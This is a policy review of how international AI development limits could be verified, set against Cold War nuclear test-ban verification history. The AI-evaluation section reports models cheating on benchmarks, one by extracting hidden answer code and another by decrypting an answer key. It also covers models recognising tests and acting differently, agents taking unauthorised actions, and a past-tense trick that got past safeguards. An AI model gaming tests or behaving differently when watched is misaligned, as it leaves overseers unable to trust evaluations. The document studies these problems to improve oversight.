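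*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, says that most of the methods it reviews need years of research. But it argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. For example, chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering, whereas inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras.

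Access would also help inspectors limit what the chips can do. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could have an operator divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. Each group could still answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the equipment but would not need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

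A proposed secure processor would work alongside an AI chip and could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work the operator declared. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Choussat and Khoja's inspections of whole companies rely on the same trade of access for technology, but they would expose much more than counting chips and checking connections. Those checks reveal how much computing power a state has and where it is, which may be sensitive, but not how its companies train their models.

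How closely inspectors have to look depends on where the parties set the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. They set the limits low because nobody knows how large a run it would take to produce a dangerous model, and because they believe a mistake could lead to human extinction. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or about four times their limit.

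Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand such chips would reach the upper limit in about 29 days, and ten would reach the lower limit in the same time. Baker and colleagues' layers are for much larger activities, such as running 3,000 chips for three months. That would take nearly 10²⁵ operations, about ten times the upper limit. Inspectors who could reliably detect a run of that size might still miss a smaller run that breached the draft agreement.

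The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have states locate their existing chips, bring them under monitoring and track new ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if inspectors could not tell what some hardware was doing, the draft would require its operator to switch it off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even where other checks leave doubt. A state willing to stop using its declared chips can therefore already meet a demand for near-certainty about them.

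The most recent proposals come partly from China. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how the United States and China could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that someone can check, and describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. These categories seem to fit the methods above. Interviews would be a form of oversight, signed records a form of proof, and taps or chip features a form of infrastructure.

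Shih and colleagues describe the methods as varying in maturity and call for more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. They also discuss research that both countries could trust. This would help because a state that had no part in designing a monitoring device would have good reason to suspect that it was also a spying device.

### What perfect monitoring would solve

Better monitoring would answer some objections to compute thresholds, such as the difficulty of detecting undeclared data centres, but not others. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public sources to identify facilities containing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large facilities, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the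 other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and a breach of the draft agreement might require only a thousand chips.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips, though this estimate rests on a single analysis. A site with 1,000 chips would use about a tenth as much power, employ fewer people and look more like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a compute threshold falls, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lose the ability to monitor declared ones. Tracking new chips would at least make it hard for a state to add to a hidden stock.

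A developer might also spread a training run over many sites. If inspectors know all the sites, the parties can catch the run by adding up all the computation that goes into each model. That total will be incomplete if some sites are hidden, so inspectors would also need to find those sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

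Tracking becomes very intrusive when it has to cover small numbers of chips. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming processors have the same computing power as 33 AI chips, so a rule covering tens of AI chips would extend to equipment that ordinary people own. A training run spread over thousands of consumer devices would escape checks designed for AI chips, although it would probably involve many people who could report it. Perfect monitoring would detect such a run too, but governments and the public might not accept the intrusion it required.

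Accounting also fails when records are falsified. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that developers' reports do not remove the need for outside checks. One such check is to re-run some of the declared work, but the results may not match exactly even if the operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total.

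When inspectors run a finished model again to check an operator's results, the new results may differ even if the operator is honest. If inspectors allow for these differences, a dishonest operator has some room to hide false results, but otherwise inspectors will accuse honest operators. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of these differences and think that fairly simple measures, such as using whole-number arithmetic, can remove all six. With perfect monitoring, inspectors would know what every chip had done and would not have to rely on the operator's records.

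With more efficient algorithms, a developer can obey the limit and still produce a dangerous model. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability every year. After three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that once took 8 × 10²⁴, twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Perfect monitoring would only confirm that the developer had complied, because the fault would be in the chosen threshold.

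The parties could lower the threshold, but that would make detection harder. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, they would have to cut the threshold to one eighth of its original level, which 125 chips could reach in a month. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also want to ban research into more efficient algorithms and other research that would weaken the agreement. Inspectors would then have to find out what researchers are working on, mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, because such work leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre.

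Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of capability forever, but they think verification could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before such models become cheap enough for many others to build. On this view, a threshold that will eventually fail can still be worth having, though it won't satisfy people who want a permanent ban.

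A model can also gain capabilities after its initial training, through further training or by using more computation for each answer. A rule that counts only the initial run would miss both, however well inspectors monitored that run. The parties could count later computation too, but they would have to decide which uses of finished models to restrict, when ordinary customers also use them. Separating training from use would not be enough, since developers increasingly use finished models to produce training data for new ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and closely monitoring activity there, but the operator would have to accept this supervision of its commercial business.

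These objections show that a limit on computation is useful only while computation remains a reasonable guide to how dangerous an AI system is. People who doubt that it is a reasonable guide have a reason to ask for a different rule, but not for more inspectors to enforce the existing one.

### Demands that states could meet

States could already count chips at declared data centres, install cameras, interview employees and protect whistleblowers. They could also begin recording new chips at the few factories that make them. These steps require consent but no new technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and whether the use is permitted. It includes only methods that could be in place within about a year, and notes that these could also help monitor future AI agreements.

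Finding out exactly what a rival's chips are doing without seeing its secrets will take more research. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little or no work was being done on most of the technical problems they had identified. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices attached to AI chips, which is far less than it would cost to replace chips whose built-in security fails. A government that says it is waiting for such devices could help pay for them.

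Further research would help inspectors find smaller hidden data centres but could not prove that none exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, also lists this problem. No state can promise that a fixed compute threshold will always keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. A negotiator who requires either guarantee before signing is asking for something that no inspected party could provide.

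Some field tests are under way. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with re-running declared work on a rack of AI chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates test equipment that a government-funded team tries to defeat. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo develops verification equipment and stands to gain from optimism about it, so the independent team's findings will be better evidence than either company's descriptions.

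Publishing the failures of verification methods also carries a risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. Yet two rival states are unlikely to trust a device whose weaknesses only one of them knows. Baker and colleagues suggest that experts from both sides examine some mechanisms openly while each side keeps other mechanisms secret.

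Tests on a rack of chips can show how often a device misses false records, how often it wrongly flags an honest operator and how much information it leaks, but not whether a state has another rack elsewhere. A government would have to test its satellite analysts separately, on data centres of different sizes. Negotiators setting a limit could then take into account the size at which the analysts begin to miss sites.

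## Whether AI evaluations are reliable enough to build standards on

A limit on computation only indirectly controls what a model can do. Governments could instead require developers to evaluate each finished model and meet a standard based on the results. Such a rule would be only as good as the evaluations, and researchers keep finding faults in them.

Some people conclude that duties and agreements should wait for better tests. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that "verification has to work before any agreement can stand on it". It contrasts AI with the missiles banned by the INF treaty, which inspectors could identify by measuring neutrons. Nobody can take a comparable reading from a model's weights to learn whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. Dong accepts that the benchmarks and tools are far from settled,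 but thinks this is why scientists from rival countries should start building them together now.

Critics make four technical complaints. A test may not measure what it is meant to measure, testers may not draw out everything a model can do, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and results may not carry over to real use. How much each matters depends on what a government wants to do with the results.

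### Tests that measure the wrong thing

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes a hidden set of automated checks. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. A model could pass one problem only if it happened to name a function "get_annotation".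 In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors picked because a model kept failing them. Even so, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16 per cent, were defective. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure further progress.

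Other errors pushed scores up. Developers train models on public code, which can include a benchmark's problems and their solutions. OpenAI first suspected this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. There is no reason to think that these inflated scores cancelled out the understatement caused by strict checks.

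OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI has an interest in how people rank its models, but Epoch AI, which runs the older benchmark itself, also rates that benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

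A model can also cheat on a well-designed task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It uses the results to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

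When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate. If a law had imposed extra duties above 100 hours, whether they applied to this model would have depended on the scoring rule.

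METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The judgement may well be right, but it relied partly on figures from the company under evaluation.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

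A model's score depends on the instructions and tools that testers give it, and on how hard they try to find ones that work. Anthropic called its Claude Opus 4.6 model "clearly under-elicited" on one capability test, meaning the testers had not drawn out all it could do, and doubted the value of the result. A regulator who saw only the score might have underestimated the model.

A standard that prescribed identical questions for every model would examine some companies' models less thoroughly than others. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. From a pool of 20 questions, they looked for the combination of up to five that worked best for each model. Some questions that suited one model did little better than chance on another. A single fixed set understated the models' ability by up to 0.08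 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues measured part of a wider problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. They showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given a random record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

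These results show that models can recognise tests when asked to. It is less clear whether they raise the question themselves and act on the answer. In work by Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested, and observed how often the models took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the thoughts made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement that developers measure after training a model not to scheme may therefore come from the model recognising the test.

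Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, also summarised by Heidari and colleagues, made similar changes to the reasoning of models with public weights but saw only a limited effect on the models' answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect varied between models in both size and direction. Regulators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

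Testers also cannot rely on models to say when they have recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues took readings from the internal computations of six models. The readings separated test questions from ordinary requests in all six, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The readings may partly reflect the format of test questions, so they don't prove that the models recognised the tests without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that the models in its experiments very rarely mentioned being tested, but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware without revealing it.

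Some evaluators have already had to take this into account. Heidari and colleagues mention one outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so frequently that the results would have been unreliable. METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This resembles the reasoning of Krass's metaphysical school, but METR also says that deep access to the developer's internal systems would help.

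### Results that do not carry over

Even a well-designed test covers only the situations its designers thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries, concludes that performance on benchmarks does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In one example, models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In other experiments, users got around safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

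The format of a test also affects its results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that nobody can predict the size of the difference from one format alone. Multiple-choice questions put directly to a model may therefore be a poor guide to how safe it will be as part of a product that writes freely and uses other software. The paper proposes testing models in every setup that developers intend people to use. This would partly solve the problem, but users will also find setups that nobody intended.

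### How little a clean result proves

A test with no failures gives weaker assurance than it seems to. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 300 independent runs all go well is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of failure-free runs, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such runs. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would still fail about 100 times a day if it were used a million times a day.

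The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that evaluators notice every failure. If the model always responds to a given question in the same way, asking 30 questions ten times each amounts to only 30 runs, and the failure rate could be almost 10 per cent. If evaluators notice only half of all failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs doubles to about 2 per cent.

A test of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe an evaluation by Coleman in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to find information online to solve 1,266 problems. In two cases it worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key, and it tried to do so in 16 others. An evaluator using a random sample of 300 of those problems would have had a 58 per cent chance of missing both successes.

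The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the test. A person who wants forbidden help will keep rephrasing the request until something works. If each new wording has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. A model that recognises tests is a harder case, because 30,000 runs without a failure might show only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

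### Certifying, triggering and reporting

An evaluation that is too weak for governments to certify a model as safe can still be good enough for them to trigger precautions or inform others of the result.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 20 per cent chance of possessing some dangerous ability. The available test detects the ability in 60 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those that don't. A positive result raises the chance that the model has the ability to 75 per cent, but a negative result lowers it only to about 10 per cent. The regulator therefore has good reason to require precautions after a positive result but little reason to certify the model after a negative one. For a negative result to lower the chance to 1 per cent, a test with the same rate of false alarms would have to detect the ability in about 96 per cent of the models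 that have it.

Precautions can be justified even when test results are inconclusive. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies would have had to hold those models back if the rules had required proof of safety, and could have released them without the extra safeguards if the rules had required precautions only after proof of danger.

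A single bad result can also matter even if no one knows how often it would recur. Dong mentions that in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber evaluations.

Someone still has to examine a bad result before acting on it. A model may succeed at a dangerous task because it found the answer key, and Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it recognises that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. Precautions that depend on bad results also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly. To counter this, a government would need to set a minimum level of testing effort or let outsiders do the testing.

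A duty to test and report requires no agreement on what counts as safe, and inspectors can check a developer's records to see whether it did the work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to disclose to approved government bodies how their models perform before and after adding safeguards. They found that leading companies rarely tested both versions and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy.

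Results from testing a model without safeguards indicate what someone could do if they stole the weights or got around the protections, while results with safeguards are closer to what ordinary users will encounter. A company that published only the results with safeguards could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Reports also have to explain how testers scored the results. METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and the reasons for them. A government that received only the 11.3-hour figure would not have known how uncertain it was. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed its report and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Legislators could improve this by giving outside evaluators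 a right to publish their conclusions.

### The harm that poor tests can do

Opponents of early rules can reply that even a duty to report may do harm. Politicians and customers may assume that a tested model is safe, even if the results come with many warnings. Developers would also have to pay for testing and, as Amodei warned, might spend their effort on requirements that matter little. Large companies could afford the testing more easily than small ones.

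Legislators might also write bad methods into law. If they had followed OpenAI's February 2026 advice and required every developer to report a SWE-bench Pro score, the law would have prescribed a benchmark that OpenAI disowned in July. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

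Rival states have another reason to distrust AI evaluations. Dong says that terms such as "responsible scaling" have also served as tools of industrial policy, and that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. A poor test would strengthen that suspicion by making it easier to believe that its designers chose it to favour their own side.

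These objections count heavily against writing a pass mark into law. They count less against reporting requirements, because a law can require developers to test for a particular danger and let a technical body set the method and revise it regularly. Developers would then face changing rules, and the technical body would gain considerable power over them. But developers would not have to keep using a test after its faults became known.

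Waiting for sound tests is a problem because a test does not stay sound. Reviewers accepted the problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but many of the faults became apparent only after stronger models had attempted the problems many times. Public benchmarks also lose value as their answers enter training data. A government that postponed every duty until the tests were sound could wait indefinitely, and it would receive fewer of the results that help researchers find the faults.

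### What would show that a test works

To measure how often a test misses a danger, researchers could train some models to have a particular ability and conceal it, mix them with models that lack it, and ask evaluators to sort them without being told which is which. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a small step in this direction, a model that researchers trained to add certain annotations to code during tests but not in ordinary use. Because the researchers know how the model behaves when it recognises a test, they can check whether a given method removes that behaviour.

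The arithmetic of clean results also applies to these trials. If evaluators found the planted ability in all 20 models they tested, the test could still miss about 14 per cent of such models. They would need about 75 successes without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the test misses fewer than 4 per cent, which is roughly what certification required in the example above. Producing that many altered versions of a leading model would be expensive, though researchers could reuse them to compare several tests.

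Each of the other complaints requires different evidence. Engineers who did not write a benchmark could attempt its tasks before anyone relies on it. Independent teams could put increasing effort into drawing out the same ability until scores stop rising, which Li and colleagues found happened after about five to seven questions. Developers could record what they expect a model to do in use and compare this with incidents after release.

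Planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so even a well-validated test would leave some doubt about its miss rate. Any validation would also become outdated as models changed. Dong rejects one-off certificates for that reason and wants evaluation to continue after release.

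## How verification demands were used in past arms control talks

Governments now discussing AI reveal little about why they demand or refuse stricter checks. Cold War negotiations are easier to study because negotiators wrote memoirs and archives have released many telegrams and internal papers. Some verification demands in those talks addressed real dangers, and others served to block agreement. Often a single demand did both because the officials who backed it wanted different things.

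### A ban on nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes their proposal for a network of 170 monitoring posts, which would detect atmospheric explosions down to 1 kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide when a suspicious tremor called for an inspection.

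Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who took part in the later technical talks, recalls in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe to Physics and Society* (2005) that Soviet scientists always rated detection as easier than the Americans did. Each group's estimates suited its government, since the Soviet Union wanted few inspections and the United States wanted strong ones. The scientists still agreed on a report, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began negotiating that autumn.

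New American data soon suggested that the scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell underground tests from earthquakes, though Burr and Montford say this suggestion turned out to be wrong. Meanwhile, physicists associated with Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, worked out two ways to evade the network. One was to test in outer space, perhaps behind the moon. A panel that Panofsky chaired and Teller sat on agreed unanimously that such tests were feasible. But its report implied that they would divert so much Soviet effort from other military work that American security might benefit.

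### Muffled explosions

The other method was to set off the bomb in a very large underground cavity. By the time the blast reaches the walls, it is too weak to deform the rock permanently, so it sends out much smaller seismic waves. Physicists call this decoupling, and in theory it could make the signal about a hundred times weaker.

The American delegation asked Hans Bethe, a physicist known to favour a ban, to explain the idea in Geneva so that it would not look like an attempt to wreck the talks. Panofsky says the Soviet scientists were stunned. They did not dispute the physics but asked whether the Americans had political motives for raising the idea.

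Later experiments confirmed that setting off a nuclear explosion in an underground cavity weakens its seismic signal, and showed the limits of the effect. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes an American explosion of 0.38 kilotons in a salt cavity in 1966. Its signal was about 72 times weaker than normal, while a calculation made just beforehand had predicted 125 times. In 1976, the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across, which was too small for the full effect. The signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker than normal, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

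To fully muffle even a 5-kiloton nuclear test, a state would need a cavity about 73 metres across and 900 metres underground, and would have to remove roughly 200,000 cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing. Experts generally consider the method impractical above 10 kilotons. The National Research Council judges that, with modern monitoring, even tests of 1 to 10 kilotons hidden this way are not credible for the countries that concern the United States.

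The seriousness of the loophole depended on how large an explosion a cavity was assumed to be able to weaken. If a cavity could weaken any explosion 70 times, a 350-kiloton test would register on the 1958 network as a 5-kiloton one. If the method became impractical above 10 kilotons, it could hide only tests up to about that size.

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) examines this kind of argument in a history of the test ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarises it, opponents of a ban could choose the most permissive assumptions about geology and construction, then reject the ban if any possibility of cheating remained. Supporters could stress the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much risk to accept. According to the bookseller Mighty Ape's description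 of the book, Gallagher blames the dominant American assumptions about verification for making stable agreement harder.

Nobody could have refuted the opponents of a test ban in 1960, because the experiments on decoupling came later. But the National Research Council finds it surprising that so few followed. The United States never prioritized or funded nuclear decoupling experiments except at very small yields, although critics of a ban cited the method for 50 years. If they thought decoupling was a decisive objection, they had good reason to find out whether it worked at yields that mattered.

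Opponents raised decoupling again in 1999, when the US Senate debated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In February 2026, a senior American official claimed that China had used it to hide a nuclear test in June 2020. Batool reports in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the organisation that runs the global monitoring network said it had detected no event consistent with such a test. The lack of a detection does not rule out a test, because decoupling would weaken the signal, but it is not evidence for the accusation either.

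### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. It first claimed the right to inspect every site, then asked for 20 visits a year, and by early 1963 was asking for seven. The Soviet Union at first offered no visits, then agreed to three a year, withdrew its consent in November 1961, and offered two or three again in December 1962.

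The United States set its inspection figures by asking for one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events, as Dean (1963) explains in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Soviet scientists had counted no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there could be as many as 100, which gave 20. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov in November 1962 that new research would allow something nearer to eight or ten. Research could reduce the number of unidentified events but could not show that one in five was the right share to inspect.

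Dean also objected to a limit of two or three visits. He told Kuznetsov that inspectors could never risk running out, so in practice they would have only one visit to use.

A simplified calculation shows that the difference between three and seven inspections was significant. Suppose five of a year's 60 unidentified events are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and recognise any test site they visit. They have a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one test with three inspections and a 47 per cent chance with seven. If there are 100 unidentified events, the chances fall to 14 and 31 per cent.

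If a cheating state would lose everything it gained from the tests once exposed, three inspections among 60 events would deter it only if the added penalty was more than about 3.3 times the gain. With seven inspections, an added penalty of about 1.1 times the gain would be enough. A government could reasonably prefer either three or seven, depending on how much it thought secret tests were worth. In SIPRI's account, Krass says that a growing number of American experts thought three would be adequate.

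The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections Dean had mentioned. Khrushchev believed the number was two to four, which would have matched the Soviet offer. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. He also objected to limiting visits to earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor anywhere else would be more suspicious.

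By April 1963, the two sides disagreed about the order of negotiation as well as the number of inspections. In a joint letter, reproduced in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the talks had reached an impasse. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and expected the rest to follow easily, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle how inspectors would work first. Their order made sense, because a visit to a small area with few instruments is worth less than a thorough search. But it also meant that the Soviet Union would have to negotiate every detail of the inspections before learning how many it had to accept.

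Khrushchev withdrew his offer in Moscow on 15 July, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The three governments then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could monitor compliance without entering each other's territory. The treaty they signed on 5 August left underground testing legal.

### What the negotiators wanted

Both governments had mixed motives. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a 1966 history of the talks by Jacobson and Stein, ranks Eisenhower's agencies by their support for a test ban. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested nuclear weapons, had the strongest doubts, followed by the Defense Department. The State Department and the president's scientific advisers were the most favourable. Christian Herter, the secretary of state from 1959, would have accepted an imperfect system that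 discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

Some of the people demanding strict inspection also wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons. In April 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff raised doubts about verification, but they also argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons "only through an energetic test program in all environments". The physicist Edward Teller likewise supported further tests while arguing that secret Soviet ones would make a full ban unworkable. Even perfect monitoring would not have answered their argument for more testing.

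When the Senate considered the 1963 treaty, the Joint Chiefs made their approval conditional on safeguards that included continued underground testing. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Atomic Energy Commission set off a bomb in Nevada on the day the hearings opened. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

A president could also demand strict checks to get an agreement through the Senate. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote, so a treaty with weak inspections might have failed even if the president considered it safe. A supporter and an opponent of a nuclear test ban could therefore both ask Moscow for the same seven inspections.

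Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that limited inspections left some risk but thought the United States would be in more danger without a nuclear test ban, because other countries would be free to test.

Khrushchev was unusually plain about his motive for resisting inspection, writing in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the fear of exposed weakness that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it can explain his resistance without assuming secret tests. Eisenhower had also given Soviet leaders some reason for concern by describing inspection as a way to open up Soviet society.

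Other events also hurt the talks. By the spring of 1960, the negotiators had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a settlement at the May summit disappeared. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the difficulties of the talks to technical uncertainty, domestic pressure to resume testing and the two sides' competition for public opinion. The Soviet Union ended the existing test moratorium in September 1961 by testing again.

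The American position on a partial test ban shows how far verification demands could drop once governments wanted a deal. In 1959, the United States hinted at a partial ban but said it would need fairly extensive controls. Senator Albert Gore had already argued that America's own instruments could police a ban on atmospheric tests. The United States proposed a ban on those terms in 1961 and 1962, and the American, British and Soviet governments accepted it in 1963.

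### Sixteen years to ratify a treaty

In 1974, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed another test limit, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which restricted underground explosions to 150 kilotons. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his defence secretary insisted on 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in an article also called *The Politics of Verification*, say that foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored any of the three limits. They think the government chose 150 mainly because it would interfere least with American weapons programmes.

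The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries observed the limit, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. During the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Analysts estimate a bomb's yield by comparing its seismic waves with those of earlier tests. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens these waves, so an analyst who applied a formula based on Nevada tests to a Soviet test without correcting for this would overestimate the yield. When researchers tried the formula on an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, it gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

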